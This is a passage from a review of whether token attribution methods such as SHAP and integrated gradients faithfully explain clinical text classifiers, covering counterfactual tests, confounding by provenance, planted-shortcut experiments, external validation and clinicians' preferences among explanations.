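Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly identifies each of the two kinds of behaviour, in the worst case over all the models. A coin flip uses no information about the model, yet it scores 0.5 on each, so the sum reaches the limit of 1.

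To see the idea of the proof, let $t$ be one number in a token's embedding, equal to 1 in the note and 0 in the baseline.

| Value of $t$ | 0 (baseline) | 0.9 | 1 (note) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Output of the second model | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If nothing else varies, completeness makes the score 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for both models, although one model's output rises near the note and the other's falls. Raising the output at the baseline to 0.70 would make both scores zero without changing either model's output between 0.9 and 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

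This worst-case result shows that SHAP scores alone guarantee nothing, not that they mislead on every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the local slope in between a quarter and half of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They changed single features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect, or whether there was a notable effect at all. SHAP and IG did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

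The theorems leave several options open. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient at the input gives the right answer, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. A user who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may also do better. Otherwise, the user can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough runs can answer the question as reliably as desired if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels.

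A doctor can test one word by running the model once without it. The word is either in the note or not, so there is no range of nearby values to search. For the same reason, the theorem, which assumes continuous inputs, does not strictly apply to deleting a word. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. With whole words, the gap between a word's score and its effect comes from interactions with other words, as in the three models where "metastatic" scored 0.35.

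### Editing facts instead of words

Deleting "metastatic" from a note shows how the model responds to a missing word, but not how it would respond to a patient whose cancer has not spread. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this difference by defining attributions as faithful only relative to a particular family of changes, and only if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. The same scores can therefore be faithful for masking tokens but unfaithful for changing concepts.

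A doctor reasons about facts, which a note can express in many ways. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a heart attack from a note that begins "Chest pain since this morning".

| Edit | New text | A doctor's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the symptom | "No chest pain this morning" | falls |
| Change its timing | "Chest pain in 2009, none since" | falls |
| Reword it | "Tightness across the chest since this morning" | stays about the same |
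| Remove the clause | | falls, but less than after a denial |

Token attributions are computed from changes like the one in the last row. A model can pass that test and fail the others. For example, if a model looked only for the words "chest pain", its output would drop after the clause is removed and also after the harmless rewording, but not after the denial. Miok and colleagues suggest detecting multi-word expressions and medical entities before explaining a prediction. That would keep "chest pain" together, but masking the phrase is still a different change from denying the symptom.

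Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, tested a nine-billion-parameter model that chooses among 24 diseases based on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Ahmed wrote four such descriptions for the test and removed whole clauses from them.

| Disease | Clause with the largest effect | Probability before | Probability after | New first choice |
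|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | "dry silvery scales peeling off" | over 99.99% | 0.12% | impetigo |
| Arthritis | "painful swelling in my joints" | 98.69% | 8.18% | cervical spondylosis |
| Malaria | "severe shaking chills" | 99.98% | 99.96% | none |
| Asthma | none | about 100% | about 100% | none |

Silvery scales are typical of psoriasis, and without them impetigo, a skin infection, is a reasonable guess. But the model gave impetigo a probability of 99.59%, while a doctor would probably keep several possibilities open. In the asthma description, the patient coughs constantly, struggles to breathe and brings up thick mucus. Removing any one of these clauses barely changed the model's output, which is the same pattern as in the "metastatic or oncology" example, but in a real model. This is consistent with redundancy but does not establish it, because Ahmed did not remove clauses in pairs.

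Some of the effect is also hard to see in probabilities this close to 100%. Without the chills, the probability that the patient did *not* have malaria doubled, from about 0.02% to 0.04%.

The psoriasis result doesn't show that the model understands what silvery scales are. A simple linear classifier on weighted word counts, which got 98.75% of the test cases right against the large model's 95.42%, would probably also react strongly to the loss of "silvery scales". Removing the phrase therefore can't distinguish medical knowledge from word matching. Changing it to "no silvery scales" would be more revealing. The study has only these four descriptions, no clinician reviewed its labels for the clauses, and Ahmed did not compare the results with SHAP.

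Being right about the present answer and being right about alternatives are also separate abilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models that answer clinical questions, calls an explanation faithful if the facts it cites support the model's current answer. A valid counterfactual is a realistic change to the case that would make a different answer more appropriate. Highlights can at best supply the first. (Edits to a patient's sex or ethnicity are a further use of counterfactuals, mainly as a test of robustness.)

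### Tests with known counterfactuals

Changing one fact in a real note is hard. A version of the note in which the patient was never intubated should also omit the sedation and the ventilator settings, and nobody knows exactly what the doctor would have written instead. The same uncertainty applies to counterfactual baselines, such as the healthy images that Geiger and colleagues generated.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by using artificial text. For their disease detection data, they specify a causal model in which a disease produces symptoms. They draw a set of symptoms, a persona and an outline for a medical forum post, and GPT-4o writes a post from these. To create the counterfactual, they change one symptom, update whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the post again from the same persona and outline with no random variation. The difference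 between a classifier's outputs for the two posts is the reference effect of that symptom.

An explanation method has to predict these effects. One measure is order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class; guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Disease detection | Average over three datasets |
|---|---|---|
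| Find a similar text, using a model trained for the same task | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with the same predicted concepts | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's activations | 0.46 | not tested |

The best method finds an existing text that has the changed symptom but otherwise resembles the original, then compares the outputs for the two texts. It still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Rewriting by a language model did badly here, although it had been the best approach on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because people wrote the counterfactuals, and language models are good at imitating human edits. The two benchmarks define a correct counterfactual differently, which matters for anyone planning to test a clinical model with notes edited by a language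 model.

One study tested a Shapley method for concepts, though it did not test token scores. For one classifier, the three symptoms with the largest true effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The Shapley method ranked dizziness, a blocked nose and weakness highest. The best of the matching methods identified the correct three.

The right answer is known for these posts, which is an advantage, but they average 311 words and have none of the shorthand or copied passages of hospital notes, so the scores may not apply to those notes.

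### Features inside the model

Another way to get from words to concepts is to examine the network's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme. If the model has a feature for "breathing failure", we might learn more about the model's reasoning from that feature's attribution than from the scores of the tokens "in", "tub" and "ated".

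Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such attributions predict the effects of interventions. They ran GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on sentences from film reviews. An autoencoder split one of the model's layers into 32,768 features, and a linear classifier was trained on these features to predict whether a review was positive. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. For a linear classifier, IG gives the same scores as SHAP when both use the same reference data.

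They then increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much more likely the model became to continue with "wonderful" than with "awful".

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural classifier | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

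SHAP was modestly successful at identifying the features that mattered, but neither of its correlations with the direction of their effects was statistically significant. The linear classifier's weights, which require no extra computation, predicted direction better. In the neural classifier, SHAP and the gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects.

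Part of the failure on direction may come from averaging. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, while scores for single sentences had small positive correlations with direction, between 0.09 and 0.14. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited themselves, so they knew what had changed. SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, when they deleted the word that carried the opinion. This may be because deleting a word shifts many features slightly rather than one feature a lot.

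The comparison is hard for SHAP because SHAP explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own choice of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people who study such features want to know about the language model. But if the classifier relied on different features from GPT-2, SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail the test. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about inferring what a model uses from a classifier trained on its activations, at least as much as a reason to doubt SHAP.

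*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) makes a fairer comparison on clinical text, because its attributions and interventions concern the same output. For each of 30 documents, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effects of about 180 internal concepts on the logit, then removed the concepts one by one and measured the true change. The estimates had an average relative error of 0.38, which is good enough to shortlist concepts whose effects a developer can then measure exactly. The names of the concepts are less certain, because a language model assigned them and may have mislabelled some.

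### Orders that predict deterioration

Even if a model responds to a word as its attribution score suggests and correctly represents the fact the word describes, that fact may not be a cause of the outcome. In the forum posts used by Toker and colleagues, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom can't change the disease, even though it should change a good model's diagnosis.

In hospital notes, treatments are the terms most easily mistaken for causes. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes models that predict whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained them on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin. Software turned the notes into standard medical concepts, which IG then scored. The highest-scoring concepts included "NPO – nothing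 by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure".

Staff stop a patient's food before an operation, when swallowing is unsafe, or when they may soon need to insert a breathing tube. An order to stop food is a sign that the patient is already in danger. In the following invented example, the order has no effect on anyone.

| Patients | Number | With the order | Risk, with or without the order |
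|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 2,000 | 1,600 | 30% |
| Less ill | 8,000 | 800 | 2% |

Of the 2,400 patients with the order, 496 (21%) deteriorate, compared with 264 (3.5%) of the 7,600 without it. A model whose only input is the order should output these risks, so the order raises its prediction by about 17 percentage points. A deletion test would confirm this effect, and a doctor would find the highlight sensible, but letting all the patients eat would not prevent any of them from deteriorating.

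If the model could also see how ill each patient was, the order should get a score of zero. The patients would be the same and the order just as harmless, so the score depends on what else the record contains. Conversely, a true cause of death can score close to zero if other words in the note already convey it.

Several details of the Chicago study make its ranking even harder to read as a list of causes. In 88% of the patients who deteriorated, the event included a transfer to intensive care, which staff decide on. An order placed before a planned operation might therefore predict a transfer even if the patient did not get worse. The researchers also gave rare concepts extra weight, so one found in 1% of hospital stays counted more than six times as much as one found in half of them. For simplicity, they explained the model of theirs that was worst at identifying the rare cases of deterioration,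 and it did worse than a model that used no notes.

In *Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients*, Martin, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found similar terms in intensive care. Their models predict death, discharge, and the start of ventilation or of drugs that raise blood pressure. IG linked "weaning" and "extubation" to the risk of these events. Weaning means gradually reducing a ventilator's support, and extubation means removing the breathing tube. Both words imply that the patient has needed a ventilator, but also that staff think the patient is getting better. A doctor could not tell from the score, whether positive or negative, if a patient should be weaned sooner.

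A high-scoring feature can be an effect of the disease rather than a cause if it was recorded after the disease began. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, applied SHAP to measurements rather than notes. They acknowledge that some measurements may date from after the admission for sepsis, so a high-scoring value could result from the disease or its treatment. They also state that their scores do not show that a feature causes sepsis. Discharge summaries carry the same risk because their writers know how the stay ended.

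Attributions may suggest what to study, but to find out whether a treatment causes harm, researchers need a randomised trial or an analysis of patient records that compares equally ill patients who did and did not receive it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known warning, which predates SHAP. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

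The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A faithful attribution method would have given "asthma" a negative score, and deleting the word in a deletion test would have raised the predicted risk. But if a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, it would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

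The neural networks in that project were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because the networks had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with terms for some pairs of features. The asthma effect appeared in that model too, but an expert could remove it, whereas a transformer has no single asthma term to delete.

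## Do sensible attributions show that a classifier is clinically robust?

In the pneumonia project, a strange rule about asthma alerted the researchers to a problem before any hospital relied on the model. In papers on clinical classifiers, researchers more often report that the top-ranked words look medically reasonable and count this in the model's favour. A hospital needs to know whether the model is clinically robust, meaning it still performs acceptably when the hospital, the patients, the writing style or the time period changes. Sensible attributions are weak evidence of this, partly because SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) don't use the patients' actual outcomes.

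### Scores that ignore outcomes

IG computes its scores from the model, the note and the baseline, while SHAP uses the model's outputs for versions of the note with some words hidden. Neither method uses whether the patient died. Outcomes at the training hospital influence the scores indirectly, because they shaped the model, but outcomes at a new hospital can't affect them.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients whose notes say "intubated", and the classifier gives all of them a 70% risk of death. At the first hospital, these patients could not breathe safely on their own, and 700 die. At the second, most are recovering from planned surgery and have the tube removed the next morning, and 150 die. As long as the notes contain the same words, "intubated" scores +1.60 at both hospitals. Yet the predicted risk matches the death rate at the first hospital and is almost five times the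 death rate at the second.

Swapping every patient's outcome would turn an AUC of 0.85 into 0.15 without changing any attributions. Even a perfectly faithful attribution method would have this limitation, which is separate from the impossibility theorems because they concern the model's own behaviour.

Attributions change when the notes change. If the second hospital writes "ETT in place", the scores for its notes will show that the model relies on different words there. Developers should treat that as a warning, but they still need the outcomes to find out whether the predictions got worse.

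### What recent papers infer

Some papers describe their attributions as showing more than the formula measures. For example, *BiPETE* is a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from record codes, and according to the paper, its IG scores "reflect the model's internal reasoning rather than absolute risk". The caution about absolute risk is fair, but IG measures contributions to an output, not steps of reasoning. The paper's ranking of codes uses only patients whom the model classified correctly, and it drops codes whose average effect has opposite signs in patients with and without the disorder. The ranking therefore uses outcomes only to filter out the model's mistakes, so it could miss a code that regularly misleads the model.

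Foppen and colleagues applied IG to a small language model on 20 breast cancer cases and found that the high-scoring tokens matched the expected clinical factors. They conclude that this "validates" the traceability that regulatory frameworks require. Twenty heatmaps can show that the software can produce a trace, but not that the model will be right about new patients. Foppen and colleagues add that the scores are statistical associations and that causal clinical reasoning needs more research.

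*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* is more cautious. It argues that clinical interpretability "requires more than highlighting salient words or spans", because a highlight doesn't reveal the concept behind it.

The September 2026 guidance *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) recommends combining SHAP with LIME, permutation importance and other methods "to strengthen interpretability and confirm robustness". In context, "robustness" most likely refers to the robustness of the explanation. The passage concerns models that have already shown good calibration and clinical utility, and it then describes a test that repeats SHAP on 1,000 resamples of the data, or with several random seeds, and compares the rankings. In the adversarial training of medical coding models, "robustness" instead meant insensitivity to small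 changes in the input.

Permutation importance is the only added method that uses outcomes. It shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls, so developers can learn about a new hospital from it only by running it on that hospital's data.

Zhang and colleagues also want developers to reject a model if its main predictors lack a plausible mechanism. They illustrate this advice with a model that predicts *E. coli* infection from MIMIC-IV measurements. SHAP ranked gender, age, sepsis, sedatives and potassium highest, which seems reasonable. But the model's AUC was 0.745, which they call modest, and they ask for external validation. They warn that features with high SHAP scores "may reflect associations, confounding, or data artefacts".

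### Shortcuts in clinical notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* lists templates, section headers, separators, boilerplate and local coding habits as likely shortcuts in notes, since they may stop predicting the outcome at another hospital. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) adds the structured data that record systems import automatically. It also describes TRACE, a tool that removes templated and copied text. Models performed almost as well on the much shorter notes, so they don't need most of this text. But this doesn't show whether they relied on it before, and the paper says only that removing it "may" make models more robust.

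Writing style can have a similar effect. *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* describes classifiers that use scan reports to categorise how a tumour is responding to treatment. Differences in style between report writers were the main cause of misclassification. For instance, some reports lacked the conclusion section that the hospital's template required. The classifiers scored substantially lower on reports from other institutions.

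Even clinically relevant words can be shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) studies language models that classify a patient's drug use as current, past or none. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) note in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* that such models infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. A highlight on "smokes" would look sensible to almost any reader of a social history, even if the model was using the word as a shortcut.

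### Confounding by provenance

A further kind of shortcut can arise when developers pool notes from several hospitals. If the outcome is more common at one of them, a model can improve its predictions by recognising where a note comes from. Researchers call this confounding by provenance. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the effect into two parts. For features of a note that have no bearing on the label $Y$, such as writing style,

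$$P(Y \mid \text{style}) = \sum_z P(Y \mid z)\, P(z \mid \text{style})$$

where $z$ is the source of the note. The second factor is the model's ability to recognise the source, and the first is how common the label is there.

Suppose a model is trained to detect mentions of drug abuse in notes from two hospitals. One hospital supplied notes from an addiction clinic, and 40% of them are positive. The other supplied ordinary notes, and 10% are positive. If the writing style reveals the hospital, the model can start from that hospital's rate before using any information about the patient. When the first hospital sends ordinary notes too, its true rate drops to perhaps 10%, but the model still starts from 40% because the style hasn't changed.

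Attributions may not reveal that a model is recognising the hospital. On the logit scale, the difference between probabilities of 10% and 40% is 1.79. If a single template heading accounts for all of that difference, it will probably rank near the top. If the model recognises the hospital from 60 small habits of abbreviation, punctuation and layout, each may score only 0.03, while "heroin" scores 0.90. A list of the top ten tokens would then contain only drug terms. Adding up the scores of all headings and punctuation marks would reveal more, but a developer would think to do this only if they already suspected that the model was using style.

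Models do pick up information about where a record came from. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used records from four hospital systems, including data other than notes. A simple classifier identified the hospital with 72.1% accuracy from a model's internal representation of a patient. Training the model to suppress this information lowered that accuracy to 39.7% and raised the AUC at a hospital left out of training from 0.819 to 0.842.

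Tan and colleagues measured how much the shortcut can reduce accuracy. They selected training texts so that about 20% from one source and 80% from the other had the label, then reversed the percentages in the test data. The two sources remained equally common overall, as did the two labels. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing combination of source and label.

| Training method | Drug abuse in social histories | Death in MIMIC-III |
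|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Discarding texts until sources and labels are balanced | 0.87 | 0.47 |

For mortality, the standard model did worse than chance in that group. Simple balancing helped more than most of the elaborate algorithms tested. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, a 2023 paper on notes from several institutions, corrects differently, by averaging a note's predictions over the possible sources. A complete reversal like the one in this test is rarer in practice than a moderate shift, so the results in the table are closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

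### Planting a shortcut to see who finds it

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a real model uses, but researchers can test an attribution method by planting a shortcut and checking whether the method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with film reviews and online comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They added invented tokens to some of the training texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on this data classified almost 100% of the test texts with planted tokens correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50% right. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions.

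They then checked how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the very top. The values below are averages for BERT over their three datasets, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
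| IG, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The gradient method, the simplest one, did best, though it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. IG with a padding baseline, the combination that Bakumenko and colleagues used for mortality notes, missed most of the shortcuts, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. The ranking doesn't hold for every model. On an older type of network, the gradient method found only about half of the shortcut tokens in most tests. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once and did not test SHAP.

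Their shortcuts were also unusually strong because they always predicted the correct label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted rarer ones by putting actors' names into 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Adding the "bad" actor to positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and adding the "good" actor to negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

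A person checking highlights could easily miss such a cue. If 0.3% of notes contain it, someone who checks 200 random notes has only a 45% chance of seeing it at all.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution helps users find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They used image classifiers, including one for hand X-rays on which a hospital tag gave away the patient's age group. Attribution methods usually highlighted the tag on images that had it, but they were unreliable when the shortcut was a blurred background. A user with a single model sees nothing unusual in the attributions for images without the shortcut.

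In a blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. For a model with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw attribution maps. The maps apparently caused some doubt, even in people who had not been warned about shortcuts. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and warning people did not lower it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations reliably exposed an unknown shortcut.

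*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It measures how well explanations distinguish models with a shortcut from models without one. This is a fair way to rank methods, but a hospital that has bought one model usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Newer work compares cases instead of models. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a classifier's prediction comes from an image and how much from the accompanying text, then flag cases in which the split is unusual for that model. In one test, a hospital marker on 6% of chest X-rays indicated an abnormal result, and the method separated the affected cases perfectly (an AUC of 1.000). In another, a marker in the image or a line beginning "Site:" in the text revealed the answer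 in 2% of cases, and the AUC was 0.987. The method works because the shortcut is rare. Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may look typical, so the method could miss a template that influences every note from a hospital.

### Is the evidence one-sided?

Developers often say that a sensible highlight proves nothing, while an odd one is a reason to investigate. But an odd highlight does not always indicate a problem with the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps tended to mark the hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it. An odd token can also be legitimate, as with the heading "discharge diagnoses".

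The second part is true if it means that attributions can't prove robustness, but too strong if it means they provide no evidence. Suppose 30% of candidate models rely on a harmful shortcut, and reviewers look at each model's highlights. A good review finds something odd in 60% of the models with a shortcut and 10% of the others. For a poor review, the figures are 20% and 15%, respectively.

| Chance that the model has a harmful shortcut | Good review | Poor review |
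|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 30% | 30% |
| After an odd highlight | 72% | 36% |
| After only sensible highlights | 16% | 29% |

Sensible highlights cut the risk almost in half when the review is good, but change it very little when the review is poor. The planted-shortcut experiments suggest that a review is good when developers know which cue they are looking for, choose a method that has found similar cues before, and examine notes that contain the cue. Looking over a few top-ten lists without a particular cue in mind is probably closer to a poor review.

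Even the 16% applies only to shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, "intubated" was a sensible word for the model to use, but the model failed because the patients the word described differed between the hospitals. Inspecting the highlights could not have lowered the risk of this failure.

An odd highlight is useful because it gives developers something specific to test. If a separator line scores high, they can remove it from a few thousand notes and measure how much the predictions and their accuracy change.

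### Testing on other patients

The direct test of robustness is to run the unchanged model on patients from elsewhere and compare its predictions with their actual outcomes. Such tests were rare for a long time. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, found that most studies used only data from the authors' own institution and just nine used data from two institutions.

In Zhang and Li's study, the AUC of an ordinary model fell from 0.865 at the training hospitals to 0.819 at the new one, and its average calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.055. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a smaller drop, from an F1 of 0.92 on notes from a sleep centre in Bern to 0.88 on 250 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The Bern doctors often list a stroke patient's risk factors together in a special section, and the model may have learned to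 rely on that format.

*Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* found no significant drop in performance when a model trained at a main campus was applied to notes from two satellite hospitals, even though those hospitals performed a different mix of operations. But all three belong to the same health system, so this is a milder test than moving to an unrelated hospital.

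*Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* shows that a model can find the right text in another hospital's notes but do worse at deciding what it means for the patient, which matters to anyone relying on highlights. Its models read epilepsy notes from the University of Pennsylvania, classified whether each patient was free of seizures, and extracted the passages that gave the seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. At the University of Michigan, extraction worked almost as well (0.89 and 0.87 agreement with human annotators, against 0.90 and 0.88), but agreement on the classification fell by 0.12. The mix of patients was similar, so a different rate of seizures is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

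Changes over time can matter as much as differences between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues recommend a strict chronological split, in which developers train on earlier patients and test on later ones. In the records that Steinkamp and colleagues examined, copied text became much more common within five years, so a model's input can change considerably even at the hospital where it was developed.

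Overall accuracy can also hide a group for whom the model fails. If accuracy is 90% for nine tenths of the patients and 50% for the rest, overall accuracy is still 86%, so Tan and colleagues report accuracy for the worst group. They also found that accuracy on the original mixture of sources did not predict accuracy after the shift. Varying the mixture step by step did predict it, because accuracy in the worst group changed almost linearly with the size of the shift. They recommend varying the mixture this way as a stress test before deployment.

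Attributions are more useful once a test at a new hospital has found errors. A developer can then compare the tokens highlighted for wrong predictions with those highlighted for correct ones. *BiPETE*, by contrast, ranks codes from correct predictions only.

### Editing the notes

Behavioural tests change one detail of the input and check whether the output responds as it should. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues altered the patient's age, gender and ethnicity in clinical notes to test models that predict outcomes from those notes. Models trained on the same data responded very differently to these changes, and the most accurate ones had not always learned the most medically plausible patterns.

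Sakib and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on discharge summaries. They asked it whether the patient had each of 16 diseases, once describing the patient as male and once as female. Gender should not matter, because the summary already documents the disease or its absence. Yet between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed, depending on the disease. A correction based on how the model's preference develops from layer to layer reduced the rate from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, the worst case, and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. Only the gender word in the question changed, so the question must sometimes have contradicted the pronouns in the summary, and the model's reaction to that contradiction may explain part of the effect.

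A list of top tokens could easily miss a classifier's sensitivity to gender words. If the logit for "yes" is +0.1 and changing the gender word lowers it by 0.2, the answer flips, even though "insulin" may have an attribution score ten times as large as the gender word's.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of counterfactual fragility from September 2026, gave six language models 150 medical exam questions. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct, then answer the new version. In one valid example, raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but made a valid change in only 63.3% of its attempts.

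In the second part of the study, adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex before each question changed 20.3% of the answers. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because the sentence described a 45-year-old by default, even when the question was about a newborn. No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the plausibility of most of the attempted changes.

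The first test would have to work differently for a classifier of hospital notes, because the classifier cannot generate its own variations. Clinicians would have to write pairs of notes, such as one that reports chest pain and one in which the patient denies it, and decide in advance how the predicted risk should change.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

For clinical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI covers what a paper should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge the risk of bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting discrimination (how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome), calibration, clinical utility, fairness, and differences between the development and evaluation data. Both guidelines focus on sound methods and complete reporting rather than on how to produce explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose their checks of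 SHAP rankings as an addition. A reporting guideline doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a paper can follow it fully even if its model performs poorly at another hospital.

Regulators also treat explanation and performance separately. The European Union's AI Act has one article on transparency, which says that users of a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and another on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published principles for good machine learning practice that call for testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after deployment. Heatmaps like those of Foppen and colleagues might help a manufacturer meet the transparency requirement, but the manufacturer would still have to show how the model performs on patients.

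## How do highlighted notes affect clinicians' judgement?

Even a classifier that performs well at a new hospital will be wrong about some patients. Highlights would make it safer if they helped clinicians notice those errors, but many studies instead measure whether clinicians like the explanation, trust the model more or decide faster. These are easier to measure, but they can all improve without clinicians deciding more accurately. If highlights only make clinicians follow the model more often, they raise accuracy when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong.

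### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States about a classifier that reads MIMIC-III admission notes and predicts death in hospital. The participants, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, included 25 nurses and three doctors. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- LIME highlighted words in two colours, one for each outcome, with darker shades for higher scores.
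- Attention-based highlighting marked the 30% of words with the highest attention weights in a single colour.
- Patient retrieval showed the three most similar patients from the training data.
- Free-text rationales gave the main reasons for and against the predicted outcome, written by GPT-4.

Fifteen participants ranked the rationales first and twelve chose LIME. Nobody chose attention, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome, since they included words like "of" and "with". Those who liked the rationales found them concise and easy to follow. Fourteen said LIME's highlights matched their own thinking, and one praised it for marking "intubated" and "unresponsive". Another preferred highlights for urgent care because they save time, and rationales when there is time to read.

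The clinicians preferred explanations they found plausible. The most popular explanations, GPT-4's rationales, couldn't show which words the classifier had used, because GPT-4 had access to the note and the prediction but not to the classifier's internals. Fifteen participants called the rationales accurate, but the survey defined "accurate" as matching clinicians' expectations. Patient retrieval increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, although it showed only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the classifier wrongly predicted death, the clinician would see three similar patients who had died, even if most similar patients had survived.

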